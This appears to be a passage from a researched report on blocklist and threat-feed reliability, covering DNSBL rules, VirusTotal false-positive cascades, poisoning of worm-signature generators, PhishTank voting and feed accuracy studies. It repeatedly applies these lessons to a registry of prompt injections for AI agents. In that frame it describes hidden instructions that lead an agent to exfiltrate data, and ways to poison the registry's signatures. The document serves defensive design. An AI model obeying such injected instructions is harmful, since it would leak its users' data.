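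- Criteria: Operators should publish their reasons for adding and removing entries, and must not add entries that don't meet them. A list of open relays must contain only open relays, so ORBS's untested servers would have broken this rule.
- Scope: Operators must disclose whether entries cover more than the evidence does, and whether subscribers should use them only for scoring. UCEPROTECT's warning about Level 3 does this.
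- Probing: Operators must have a specific reason to test a server, such as a complaint, and should not run automatic retests more than once a day.
- Evidence: Operators should keep an audit trail for every entry, preferably a public one. They can withhold details that would help spammers, such as the location of a spam trap.
- Expiry: Entries should be temporary unless the reason for them still exists. Lists that detect abuse quickly can use very short periods, because they will soon catch anyone who starts again. Lewis and Sergeant have found that errors on some automated lists increase as the last detection gets older.
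- Removal: Owners should have a private way to ask for removal. Operators should reply within two days and must reply within seven, unless they have already told the owner that further discussion won't help. Many lists can remove any address on request without asking questions, provided they limit repeated requests and can list the address again.
- Fees: Operators must not require payments or charitable donations for removal or for faster handling. They may charge subscribers. This rules out both SORBS's donation and UCEPROTECT's express fee.
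- Test entries: Operators should provide the test addresses that Levine describes, and subscribers should check them periodically.
- Shutdown: Operators must give warning, preferably for a month or more, and must not list the entire internet. They should keep the domain registered indefinitely.

The expiry rule would have helped a company that bought 1,024 addresses in 2016. *We bought a /22 and +400 IPs are listed in SORBS* (Ursin, 2016) quotes the company's message to other network operators. More than 400 of the addresses were still on SORBS, apparently because the previous owner had used them for spam between 2013 and 2015. The company had to contact Proofpoint to get them removed.

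None of the closures followed every shutdown rule. Bruns gave nine months' warning but then listed everyone. NJABL's operators used almost exactly the procedure the document suggests, but let the domain lapse. Proofpoint emptied its lists but gave hardly any warning.

The document's "Conflict of Interest" section covers only fees. It doesn't address operators who list their competitors, although Brown owned an internet provider when he listed two others.

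The document also lets list operators choose almost any criteria, as long as they disclose them. It even accepts "spite listings" of people who have insulted the operator. Sucuri reports that UCEPROTECT threatens to list the address of anyone who contacts it to announce legal action. This rule would allow that because the threat is public. Disclosure helps mail operators decide whether to use a list, but it does much less for listed senders, who have no say in that decision.

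### Who could enforce the rules

RFC 6471 recommends that mail operators avoid lists that charge for removal, but it is an informational document, not an internet standard, and binds nobody. The participant in the European dispute who said that it "prohibited" paid removal was overstating the case. Many operators also choose a list once and never reconsider it.

The makers of mail software have more influence, because many mail operators keep the default settings. Apache SpamAssassin includes a list in its defaults only if the list meets certain conditions. For example, the list's operator may refuse queries from heavy users but must not deliberately send them wrong answers. In Apache SpamAssassin's *Bug 6251*, a contributor suggested that charging for removal should probably disqualify a list automatically.

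Websites that display blocklist results also affect which lists people take seriously. Warnings from MxToolbox made Sucuri's customers worry about UCEPROTECT. RIPEstat, an information service run by Europe's registry of internet addresses, used to show only two blocklists, including UCEPROTECT. After the complaints, RIPEstat's *Project Blocklists 2021* (2021) invited suggestions for choosing lists, and one contributor asked for clear rules on how entries are added and removed and how long they last. Teuschel (2022) reported on the redesign in *Blocklists on RIPEstat*.

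But changing the defaults protects only those who update their software or review their settings. The administrator still using NJABL in 2019 had done neither for that part of his server since the list closed almost six years earlier.

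## Poisoned malware samples: the VirusTotal experiment and attacks on signature generators

ORBS, UCEPROTECT and Osirusoft did harm mostly through their operators' decisions. Antivirus companies also had to deal with outsiders who could influence what their products blocked. The companies have pooled suspicious files and verdicts through VirusTotal since 2004, and some copied each other's verdicts without checking them. Between about 2009 and 2013, unidentified attackers used shared samples to make several products block legitimate printer software, drivers and games programs. Two research groups had already shown in 2006 that misleading samples could defeat software that writes detection rules automatically.

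### How a verdict spreads

VirusTotal checks each submitted file or web address with more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*. The submitter and the companies behind the scanners can see each scanner's result. VirusTotal also sends these companies samples that their scanners may have missed. Paying customers can obtain the submitted files themselves.

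Suppose one company detects a new password-stealing program on Monday. By Tuesday its competitors have the file and know that somebody considers it malicious. They can examine the file themselves or add it to their own lists without examining it.

By 2010 antivirus companies were receiving tens of thousands of samples a day, so they had to automate much of the work. Product tests gave them another reason to copy one another's detections. Kaspersky Lab's *On the way to better testing* explains that some testers used hundreds of thousands of files, could verify only a subset, and classified the rest partly by running several scanners. If a tester counts a file as malware once four scanners have flagged it, a company that examined the file and correctly found it harmless scores worse than one that copied the mistake.

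### Ten false detections

In 2009, a German computer magazine tested whether antivirus companies copied each other's detections. It created one harmless file, asked Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, to detect it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners detected it.

Kaspersky Lab then ran a larger version for journalists visiting Moscow in January 2010. It created 20 harmless programs and added false detections for ten of them. Over the next few days it uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal again. After ten days other companies were detecting all ten falsely labelled files, with as many as 14 companies following Kaspersky Lab's lead. The journalists received the files so they could repeat the check.

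The other ten programs could have shown how often scanners flag such files when there is no false detection to copy, but Kaspersky Lab's account gives no result for them. That result would have been useful because copying was not the only possible cause. ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) points out that several companies flagged only one or two of the files, and that one online scanner called them only suspicious. Some scanners also use heuristics, general rules for spotting suspicious features, which can flag a harmless program without any copying. ESET competes with Kaspersky Lab, but it had not flagged any of the files and so had no copying of its own to excuse.

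Copying probably still explains much of the result, since the magazine's file had spread in the same way. Kaspersky Lab acknowledged that heuristics had caused some of the detections, and that it had sometimes followed other companies too. At most 14 companies, therefore, copied the detections.

The false detections may also have affected other programs. ESET noted a report that at least two products had flagged a trivial program made with the same compiler and settings as the test files. If those products had begun flagging the compiler's output in general, removing the ten original entries would not have fixed the problem.

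Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, reported a similar experiment in which it issued no false verdict itself. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that Dr.Web had sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and told it they were clean. Seven products flagged the files, and a week later half of the products did. This is weaker evidence than the Moscow experiment because it is an executive's recollection of a two-file test more than three years earlier. But it suggests that an honest mistake can spread as easily as a planted one.

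Some KrebsOnSecurity readers defended copying other companies' verdicts, arguing that no company could analyse every new sample and that sharing loses its purpose if everyone has to repeat everyone else's work. That is a good reason to accept some outside verdicts, but a company can still make checks that take less work than a full analysis. Sharov described comparing files with a large collection of known clean ones, although he admitted that no collection is complete.

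ESET and Kaspersky Lab soon stopped arguing about the details and agreed in a joint statement, Kaspersky Lab's *Cascading false positives*, that VirusTotal was not to blame and that its operator had never endorsed using it to validate samples. A registry's count of how many deployers have listed an item should not be treated as validation either. If 14 deployers list an item but 13 copied the first, the count reflects only one opinion, so subscribers need to know which deployers examined the evidence themselves.

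### The allegations against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015, Reuters published a much more serious accusation in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015). Two former employees said Kaspersky Lab had spent more than ten years secretly tricking competitors, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into blocking good files. They said Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies he thought were copying its work.

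The alleged method differed from the 2010 experiment. As Reuters described it, an attack would have worked like this:

1. The attacker takes a legitimate file found on many computers, such as part of a printer driver.
2. The attacker inserts malicious code into a copy and sends the copy anonymously to VirusTotal.
3. An antivirus company receives the copy and correctly classifies it as malicious.
4. The company's software looks for similar files and finds the original on customers' computers.
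5. It blocks or removes the original.

Checking the sample would not have prevented this, because the sample did contain malicious code. The mistake came in the fourth step, when the software applied a correct verdict to a file that only resembled the sample. Prompt fingerprints carry the same risk, since they also match near copies.

Attacks of this kind did happen. In March 2013, many Microsoft customers complained that the company's antivirus program had quarantined printer code. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's antimalware research, took about six hours to discover that the cause was bad code somebody had put into a legitimate file. Over the following months, his team found thousands of other altered files. Avast found doctored network drivers in several language versions, and a former AVG executive described waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years.

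Kaspersky Lab denied the accusations and said it had been a victim itself. Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, wrote that over a period of months his company had received several dozen doctored copies of the Steam games program, Mail.ru's game centre and the QQ messaging program. The attackers seemed to know where automatic systems would look, and had put the malicious code there. False positives began in November 2012, when the developers released new versions that resembled the doctored files in Kaspersky Lab's database. An entry in the database could therefore cause no trouble until a developer updated a legitimate program.

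A second Reuters report, on 28 August, described emails that Eugene Kaspersky had apparently written in 2009, proposing to use false positives against AVG and recalling a successful attack on a Chinese competitor in 2002 and 2003. But Reuters noted that the emails didn't confirm an attack on AVG. Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails "may not be legitimate" and came from anonymous sources with a hidden agenda.

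Somebody almost certainly sent doctored files to antivirus companies, because Microsoft, Avast, AVG and Kaspersky Lab all described receiving them. Who did it remains unknown. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident, and its sources declined to describe any specific attack in detail. A Symantec manager quoted by The Register (2015) said his company had investigated and had some suspects, but Kaspersky Lab was not one of them. The Register thought the accusation unlikely because Kaspersky Lab would have lost its competitors' cooperation if caught. The emails, if genuine, are fairly strong evidence that Eugene Kaspersky was willing to attack AVG, but not that he did.

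The victims couldn't settle the question either. Kaspersky Lab (2015) says that leading antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to compare what they knew. According to Eugene Kaspersky, they considered whether another antivirus company was responsible or a powerful attacker was learning how to get malware past their products. Batchelder had told his staff not to look for the culprit, because the weakness to fix was the whole industry's reliance on trust. This was a sensible priority. A registry that accepts anonymous reports may never find out who sent a false one, so its checks have to work without that information.

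### What VirusTotal and the companies changed

VirusTotal had started to address false positives six months before the Reuters report. VirusTotal (2015) explained in February that large software developers could now share lists of their legitimate files. If a scanner flagged one, VirusTotal alerted the scanner's maker and removed the mistaken verdict from the file's total. It also tagged the file before passing it on, so that other companies wouldn't copy the mistake. In its first week, with only Microsoft taking part, the project led to the correction of more than 6,000 false positives.

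*VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* (Grooten, 2015) contrasts this with the Clean file Metadata eXchange, an industry project that tells antivirus companies about clean files in advance. VirusTotal's project corrects a mistake after a scanner has made it. Both are forms of allowlist that depend on developers to supply information. The false positives of November 2012 affected newly released versions, so a developer would have to submit every update before releasing it. VirusTotal also invited only very large developers to join. A small shop whose website somebody has falsely reported to an AI agent registry is unlikely to be on such an allowlist.

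In May 2016 VirusTotal tightened its rules about who could use the verdicts. VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) required any company that received other companies' antivirus results to put its own scanner on the public site. New scanners also needed certification or an independent review. The announcement reminded companies not to copy each other's signatures without further scrutiny. (A signature is a pattern that software uses to recognise an attack, and so a kind of content entry.)

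A Trend Micro executive told Infosecurity Magazine, in *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses*, that some small companies had been using VirusTotal's data in place of their own signatures. The new rule made it harder to take verdicts without contributing any. It did less to stop copying, because a company could contribute a scanner whose verdicts were copied from other companies. VirusTotal offered an address for reporting abuse and threatened to cut off offenders, but copying is hard to prove if two companies have seen the same file.

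The antivirus companies made changes too. AVG said the bad samples stopped after it added special filters and improved its detection engine, and Kaspersky Lab said it changed its algorithms. Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies no longer accepted competitors' verdicts so readily. They gave no figures, and the attackers may simply have lost interest.

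### Software that writes its own entries

In the attacks of 2012 and 2013, software generalised from one bad file to others that resembled it. Automatic signature generators are designed to generalise, by extracting a pattern that a collection of reported attacks have in common. In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) give two reasons for automating this work. There may be little time between the discovery of a weakness and the first attacks on it, and software can find and match such patterns efficiently.

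Suppose a registry for AI agents used such a generator and received three reports of hidden instructions on invoice-template sites. All three texts contain the address where the agent is told to send stolen data and the phrase "payment due within 30 days", so the generator produces a signature that requires both.

An attacker can now spoil the signature in two ways. The attacker can leave the payment phrase out of the next attack, so the signature no longer matches and the attack gets through. Or the attacker can submit fake reports that contain the payment phrase but not the address. The reports then have only the phrase in common, so the new signature blocks ordinary invoices.

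The researchers of 2006 demonstrated both kinds of failure on Polygraph, a generator designed to stop worms, which are malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Polygraph*, had built it for worms that change their contents with every copy. Such a worm can scramble most of itself, but it usually needs a few fixed bytes to exploit the weakness in its target. Polygraph compares suspicious messages with harmless ones to find those bytes. It can produce three types of signature:

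- Conjunction: a message matches if it contains all the listed strings, in any order.
- Token subsequence: the strings must also appear in a particular order.
- Bayes: each string has a score, which is higher if the string is more typical of suspicious messages than of harmless ones. A message matches if its total exceeds a threshold.

### Fake attacks sent alongside real ones

*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes a worm that sends one or two fake messages with every copy of itself. The fakes look suspicious enough to end up in Polygraph's collection of attacks, but they lack the bytes the real attack needs.

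Polygraph groups similar messages to separate attacks from stray harmless ones, and it favors groups whose common pattern rarely occurs in harmless traffic. Each fake therefore contains random strings copied from the worm it accompanies. These strings are longer than the few bytes that all the worms share, so they are even rarer in harmless traffic. Polygraph tends to pair each worm with its own fake, which produces signatures that don't match the next copy of the worm.

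For Bayes signatures, the researchers put pieces of ordinary text in the fakes. One test used "Firefox/0.10.1", which appeared in 12.2% of normal web requests, and "shockwave-flash". The first string has 14 characters, which yield six overlapping nine-character pieces. Each piece gets a score, so an ordinary request containing the whole string collects up to six scores and can look more suspicious than the worm. With one fake per worm, at the highest threshold where Polygraph still caught every worm, it also flagged 11.74% of harmless requests. Above that threshold, it missed every worm.

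The researchers rebuilt Polygraph from its published description and used 100,459 real web requests as the harmless collection. They then repeated the attack with two different pairs of ordinary strings, 45 times with the first pair and 20 times with the second. Each run used five worm copies. The attack prevented useful signatures in these shares of the runs:

| Signature type | First pair, 1 fake per worm | First pair, 2 fakes | Second pair, 1 fake | Second pair, 2 fakes |
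|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73% | 89% | 65% | 95% |
| Token subsequence | 60% | 73% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three at once | 44% | 62% | 20% | 85% |

Perdisci and colleagues conclude that one fake per worm could stop Polygraph from producing a useful signature most of the time. Their results don't quite support this, because all three signature types failed together in only 44% and 20% of the runs with one fake per worm. Two fakes per worm did succeed in most runs.

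The Polygraph paper had reported that the system still worked when at least 80% of the supposed attacks were harmless messages included by accident. One deliberate fake per worm makes up only 50% of the supposed attacks, yet it ruined nearly every Bayes signature. A registry that has tested its software on honest mistakes therefore knows little about how well the software would withstand poisoning.

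Filtering out the ordinary strings would be hard. Perdisci and colleagues found about 300 candidate strings in 5,000 web requests, and an attacker can change strings every few minutes. They recommend better checks on what enters the collection, using several sensors that examine what a message does.

### Real attacks with misleading features

A signature generator can be misled even if every sample is checked perfectly. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song misled their own generator using only real, correctly labelled attacks. Their worm carried unnecessary strings, which they called red herrings.

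In the simplest version, every early copy contains the same 400 unnecessary strings, so the conjunction signature requires all 400. The attacker then drops one string, and the signature misses every new copy. After the defenders catch a new copy and update the signature, the attacker drops another string. This can continue for 400 rounds.

Another version doesn't require the attacker to watch for updates. Each copy includes each unnecessary string with probability $p$. A string stays in the signature only if all the samples collected so far contain it. With $\alpha$ unnecessary strings and $s$ samples, about $\alpha p^s$ strings remain. A new copy matches only if it contains every one of them, so the expected share of attacks that the signature misses is

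$$F(s) = 1 - p^{\,\alpha p^{s}}$$

With 400 unnecessary strings and $p = 0.995$, the formula gives these results:

| Attacks collected | Unnecessary strings still in the signature | New attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 380 | 85% |
| 100 | about 242 | 70% |
| 500 | about 33 | 15% |
| 1,000 | about 3 | 1% |

More reports help, but slowly. When the researchers added such strings to a real attack on a web server program, the miss rates closely followed the formula.

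They also modelled a worm spreading among a million vulnerable computers while defenders watched 1,000 internet addresses. If five samples were enough for a correct signature, the worm infected 4,990 computers, or about 0.5%, before the defenders stopped it. If the attacker added red herrings and dropped them one at a time, it infected 330,000, or 33%, though no real worm had spread this way. The model favoured the defenders by assuming that every new signature reached everyone instantly.

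The result depends on the generator. Hamsa, a newer one, stops adding strings to a signature once it matches few enough harmless messages. After 100 samples, Hamsa missed 5% of attacks in the case where Polygraph missed 70%. An attacker who could also insert fake samples could still delay Hamsa.

Bayes signatures resisted the red herrings, but an attacker can exploit them by choosing strings that occur together in one kind of legitimate message and putting only some of those strings in each attack. Legitimate messages that contain the full set then score higher than the attacks. The defenders have to block those messages or miss all the attacks, and collecting more samples doesn't help. For email, Newsome and colleagues suggest that spammers could use the vocabulary of job offers, since few people would want to risk blocking one. An attacker who wanted to harm a particular company could similarly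 fill prompt injections with phrases from its invoices.

Testing a signature against a reliable collection of harmless messages would reveal this problem, but an attacker may be able to tamper with the collection too. Newsome and colleagues point out that using old messages doesn't stop a patient attacker, who can send harmless messages containing the chosen strings months before the attack. A registry should therefore control the sources of its harmless test texts as carefully as it checks reports of attacks.

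A generator for prompt injections would face a harder task than Polygraph did, because a reworded injection may contain no necessary string to find.

Newsome and colleagues recommend running the vulnerable program and observing which parts of the message cause the harm, since this would ignore strings that have no effect. A registry could try something similar by removing one phrase at a time from a reported injection and checking whether a test agent still obeys it. In the invoice example, the agent would still send the data after the payment phrase was removed, so the maintainer would know to leave that phrase out of the entry. The registry would need to repeat each test several times because an agent doesn't always respond to the same text in the same way.

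## PhishTank and open threat feeds: what measurements show about accuracy

Shared lists contain both ordinary mistakes and planted ones. Researchers have looked for them on PhishTank, where volunteers voted on suspected phishing sites, and in dozens of feeds of malicious addresses and files. They found few clear mistakes, although some entries would have blocked eBay or Dropbox. The feeds missed most attackers, and it was usually impossible to tell whether a particular entry was right.

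### How PhishTank's users voted

A phishing site imitates a bank or a shop so that visitors will enter their passwords. Anyone could send PhishTank the web address of a suspected phishing site. Registered users then looked at the site and voted on whether it was phishing. After enough votes, PhishTank published the result and passed confirmed sites to anti-phishing tools. It hid the tally from users until they had voted, so that they wouldn't copy one another's votes.

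*Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) examined 200,908 reports made to PhishTank from February to September 2007. In total, 3,798 users took part and cast 881,511 votes, but two anti-phishing organisations supplied 62% of the reports and 25 moderators cast 74% of the votes. PhishTank may have changed its rules since then.

The number of votes per user followed a power law. Among users who voted at least 30 times, the share who voted more than $x$ times was roughly

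$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{30}\right)^{-0.646}$$

By this formula, about 23% of them voted more than 300 times and 5% more than 3,000 times. Participation this uneven weakens the protection a crowd is supposed to provide, where many honest votes outweigh a bad one. A single very active user who became dishonest or stopped voting could affect a large share of the decisions.

### How often they were wrong

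PhishTank users voted down only 3% of reports. Most of these were honest mistakes by people who had reported ordinary spam or another kind of scam. Users voted down 44% of reports from one-time submitters, compared with 1.2% from the most active. Ignoring everyone who had submitted fewer than 100 reports would still have left 40% of the invalid reports.

Wrongly confirming a legitimate site as phishing is the more harmful error, because anti-phishing tools may then block the site. Moore and Clayton found 39 such cases, which PhishTank later reversed. Most involved real banks. Users had confirmed the main websites of eBay and two American banks as phishing. PhishTank also reversed three decisions that had cleared phishing sites. The original vote had been unanimous in 12 of these 42 cases.

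The count of 42 mistakes in about 176,000 decisions is very low, but it includes only mistakes that somebody disputed. A small credit union that had never heard of PhishTank, for example, might not have disputed one. When PhishTank reversed a decision, it overwrote the old result without keeping a public record, and Moore and Clayton started checking for reversals only after they noticed this.

Users also tended to make the same mistakes. Moore and Clayton couldn't see how individuals had voted, so they looked for users who mostly took part in disputed votes. These 161 users had voted on the same reports nearly ninety times as often as chance would predict. They may have been working together, but Moore and Clayton thought it more likely that the same sites had confused them. Either way, adding more voters of this kind wouldn't correct the error.

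### The cost of waiting for votes

Moore and Clayton compared PhishTank with the private list of a company whose employees checked sites themselves, over four weeks in July and August 2007. The two lists together contained 11,315 phishing sites, not counting those of one large gang. PhishTank listed 73% of them and the company listed 77%.

PhishTank received reports of sites on both lists 11 minutes earlier than the company on average, but confirmed them 16 hours later. The company took an average of eight seconds from report to confirmation, which left very little time for a careful check, probably because one employee often did both in a single step. The company's list didn't include rejected sites, so Moore and Clayton couldn't compare its accuracy with PhishTank's.

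Some of PhishTank's delay was avoidable. The large gang, known as rock-phish, gave each recipient a slightly different web address under the same domain. PhishTank treated every address as a new case, so users cast 550,851 votes on 3,260 domains, or about 169 votes per domain. They still wrongly cleared one address after confirming five others under the same domain.

### Earning trust by always voting yes

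PhishTank gave more weight to users who had voted accurately in the past. But 97% of the reports were true, so anyone could build a good record by voting "phishing" every time. The shop owner with thirty accounts could do this for a month and then use all thirty to confirm a false report about the competitor. The rock-phish addresses would make building those records even easier, because a simple program could recognise them.

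Moore and Clayton considered several other defences and found problems with each:

- A limit on votes per user would hold back the most useful volunteers, while an attacker could open more accounts.
- A ban after a fixed number of mistakes would remove people who contribute a lot. The most active submitter also had the most invalid reports, 578.
- A ban on anyone with more than 5% invalid reports would exclude 44% of submitters and lose 8,433 true reports. An attacker could stay below 5% by adding easy, correct ones.

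One proposal was to rely on the moderators alone during a suspected attack. This would have been practical because moderators already cast most of the votes, but it would have given 25 people complete control. A registry for AI agents could make voting yes without checking less useful by mixing in pages it already knows to be harmless. If half the pages were harmless, an account that always voted yes would be right only about half the time.

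Despite these weaknesses, volunteers can find threats that other systems miss. Chia and Knapskog (2012), in *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security*, studied Web of Trust, whose users rated websites. Participation was uneven there too, but Web of Trust identified more bad domains than three automated services. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, tracked the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which had more than 4,000 volunteers. Existing abuse-detection systems had flagged 58.4% of the domains on its blocklist before the coalition listed them. For domains related to COVID-19, the figure was 25.1%. The other three-quarters may have been valuable early warnings, but other systems may not have flagged some of them because they were harmless.

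### Measuring threat feeds

Threat feeds usually don't involve a vote. Their operators collect entries from decoy computers, customers' reports, malware analysis and other feeds. Li, Dunn and colleagues, in *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), measured 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of file fingerprints, both free and paid, from December 2017 to July 2018. They grouped the address feeds by type of threat, such as "scan" feeds, which list computers that probe the internet for weaknesses. They used six measures:

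| Measure | What it means | Result for address feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Number of entries | 1,572 to 425,967 in scan feeds |
| Differential contribution | Share of a feed's entries missing from one other feed | Usually over 99% in four of six categories |
| Exclusive contribution | Share of a feed's entries found in no other feed | 73% of all scan entries were in only one feed |
| Delay | Time from an entry's first appearance in any feed | Less than a day to several days |
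| Accuracy | Share of entries that belong in the feed | 21 of 47 feeds listed addresses of popular sites |
| Coverage | Share of the real threats that the feed includes | Under 2% for all scan feeds combined |

A feed's differential contribution is the percentage of its entries that are missing from another feed, and the remaining percentage is the overlap. If the differential contribution is 99%, the overlap is 1%.

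Nobody has a complete list of malicious addresses, so Li and colleagues could only set an upper limit on accuracy. They collected addresses that a feed shouldn't contain, such as those of sites that stayed among the 25,000 most popular. They also included content delivery networks, which serve many websites from the same addresses. If $A$ is the feed and $H$ is the set of addresses that shouldn't be in it, then

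$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{|A \setminus H|}{|A|}$$

One paid malware feed added 217,073 addresses, of which 3,489 belonged to content delivery networks, so its accuracy was at most 98.4%. Some of those 3,489 addresses may have delivered malware, but blocking them would also have cut off harmless sites. The same feed listed an address used by Dropbox, and a free feed listed one used by GitHub.

Li and colleagues estimated the feeds' coverage using a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Computers have little legitimate reason to contact an unused address, so one that contacts many is probably scanning. The telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses in the first three months of 2018, and all the scan feeds together contained fewer than 2% of them. The feeds contained only about 10% of the computers that had probed more than 10,000 of the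 telescope's addresses in a day.

The telescope also gave a better estimate of delay. Most scan feeds typically listed an address one to three days after the telescope first recorded it, and the slowest took almost nine days. By then a scanner might have moved to another address.

### What agreement between feeds can show

Most entries in the scan feeds appear to be correct, even though the feeds overlap little. The telescope had recorded 85% of the addresses in these feeds. Since 73% of scan entries appeared in only one feed, most of those single-feed entries must have been real scanners too. The two percentages cover slightly different periods, but the difference in timing is too small to change the conclusion.

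Low overlap is normal, even between accurate feeds, when each covers only a small share of malicious addresses. Suppose there are a million malicious addresses and two feeds each list a random 20,000 of them. The feeds would have about 400 addresses in common, or 2% of each list.

High overlap doesn't prove accuracy either. The antivirus companies copied each other, but two lists can also overlap because they use the same source. Of the reports that appeared in both PhishTank's list and the private company's, 63% came from one PhishTank user, PhishReporter. Moore and Clayton understood PhishReporter to be an organisation that collected phishing reports and probably supplied both lists.

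Disagreements between file feeds and other sources are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues searched VirusTotal for 80,000 files from a Facebook feed. About half were there, but no scanner had flagged them. Facebook's members may have listed many harmless files, or they may have found malicious browser extensions aimed at Facebook users, which ordinary antivirus scanners had missed. Counting how many sources agree can't distinguish between these explanations, so somebody has to examine the files.

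### Does paying buy accuracy?

*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared feeds from two leading vendors in a market where a subscription costs about $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers. For those groups, an average of only 2.5% to 4.0% of the entries from 2013 to 2018 appeared in both feeds. When both vendors listed the same item, one listed it about a month after the other on average. The paid feeds shared almost no entries with four free ones.

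Bouwman and colleagues had no independent record of what the attackers had used, so these results don't show how accurate the paid feeds were. If the entries were correct, each vendor missed most of what the other found. If many were wrong, the vendors may have missed less, but customers were paying for false alarms.

In interviews with 14 security professionals in 2019, Bouwman and colleagues found that buyers of threat feeds liked smaller, carefully selected ones because they took up less of their analysts' time. Buyers worried much less about missed threats and rarely used formal measures of quality. This makes sense if an analyst reads each alert before acting on it, but a deployer whose agents block automatically has more reason to measure a feed's errors.

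Other evidence on whether paid lists are more accurate is mixed. One paid service in the study by Li and colleagues listed over 100 reserved addresses, which should never appear on the public internet. A simple check would have removed them. But *BLAG* (Ramanathan, Mirkovic and Yu, 2020) cites earlier research in which three paid Spamhaus lists caught more than 80% of spammers and misclassified under 2% of legitimate senders. Some paid lists are probably better than free ones, but a buyer can't tell which from the price.

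### Blocking everyone who shares an address

A correct entry can still block the wrong people, because many customers of an internet provider may share one public address, and some providers give each customer a new address every day. In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020) looked for both kinds of address on 151 free blocklists over 83 days in 2019 and 2020.

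They found shared addresses by contacting users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. If two programs with different identities answered from the same address at the same time, at least two people were probably using it. They found reassigned addresses by checking the logs of measurement devices on customers' premises and selecting devices whose address changed about once a day. They also treated the surrounding block of 256 addresses as reassigned, which may have been too broad in some cases.

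| | Shared addresses | Reassigned addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on blocklists | 29,700 | 22,700 |
| Listings (one address can be on several lists) | 45,100 | 30,600 |
| Blocklists affected | 60% | 53% |
| Average time on a list | Up to 10 days | Up to 3 days |

Ramanathan and colleagues found that shared addresses and reassigned addresses each made up just over 1% of the 2.2 million listed addresses. The real shares were probably higher, since the researchers could detect shared addresses only where several people used BitTorrent, and reassigned ones only near a measurement device.

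The researchers found only two users for 68.5% of the shared addresses and fewer than ten for 97.8%, but one address had at least 78. The longest listings lasted 44 days, the whole of the second monitoring period, so they may have continued after it ended. The address with 78 users was not necessarily listed for that long.

If an address goes to a new customer every day, even a three-day listing mostly blocks people who had nothing to do with the attack. Leased addresses can cause the same problem over longer periods. In February 2025, leased blocks of addresses were 2.89 times as likely to appear on blocklists as other blocks.

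Ramanathan and colleagues also surveyed 65 network operators, of whom 59% used blocklists to block traffic directly. The researchers recommend different responses for different attacks. During a flood of traffic that could take a network offline, blocking some innocent users may be worth it. For spam, a mail server can use greylisting, which temporarily refuses a message and accepts it if the sender tries again, so an honest sender's message is delayed instead of lost.

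### BLAG: combining lists for one network

Merging many blocklists catches more attackers but also combines the lists' mistakes. BLAG tries to remove the mistakes that matter to a particular network. To do this, it needs a sample of addresses that the network's operators know to be legitimate.

1. Scoring. An address gets a score of 1 on every list that currently includes it. After a list removes the address, its score there gradually falls towards 0.
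2. Removing likely mistakes. BLAG uses the kind of software that recommends films by finding patterns in viewers' ratings. Here it looks for listed addresses whose scores resemble those of the known legitimate ones.
3. Widening. BLAG extends some of the remaining entries to blocks of 256 addresses, but only if a block contains no known or suspected legitimate address.

In an example from the paper, a known legitimate address scores 0, 0.7 and 0.4 on three lists, and a second address scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. BLAG rates the second address 0.84 on its scale of likely mistakes, which is above the cut-off of 0.8, so it leaves that address out. A third address, which scores 0.1, 0 and 0, is rated 0.12 and stays on the list.

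Ramanathan, Mirkovic and Yu tested BLAG on data from 2016, using 157 free blocklists. For email, they had about 26,000 addresses that had sent spam and 4,000 that had sent legitimate messages to 37 volunteers:

| Method | Spammers blocked | Legitimate senders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Best single list | 4.7% | 0% |
| All lists merged, including old entries | 19.4% | 11% |
| BLAG without widening | 19.3% | 1.3% |
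| BLAG | 69.7% | 5% |

The second step removed almost nine-tenths of the wrong blocks and let hardly any more spammers through. Widening then more than tripled the number of spammers caught, but it also raised the number of legitimate senders blocked from about 52 to 200. That would be far too many for everyday email, but BLAG is meant for emergencies, when a network's usual defences have failed or can't keep up.

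The checks on widening entries were essential, because extending every entry to its whole block wrongly blocked between 30% and 75% of legitimate addresses in the researchers' three tests. UCEPROTECT's broader lists deliberately include legitimate addresses that share a block with a listed one.

BLAG can't reliably detect a poisoned list. An attacker could copy a respected blocklist, add a few important public servers and offer the result as a new list, with the false entries among thousands of correct ones. BLAG would catch the false entries only if their scores resembled those of the network's legitimate addresses, so it relies on operators to choose their lists carefully.

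### MISP's warning lists

A much simpler safeguard is to check new entries against a list of things that people often report by mistake. MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat information, maintains dozens of these warning lists. They cover popular websites, banks, universities, cloud providers' addresses and the fingerprints of harmless files. One contains 8.8.8.8, an address where Google answers domain name lookups. It can easily end up in a report about malware because malicious programs use it, but ordinary programs use it too.

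When an entry matches a warning list, MISP displays a notice beside it. Software that fetches entries from MISP can also filter out the matches. Some lists require an exact match, while others look for a domain within a web address, an IP address within a range or a pattern within a text. This kind of check would probably have flagged the votes against eBay before PhishTank published them.

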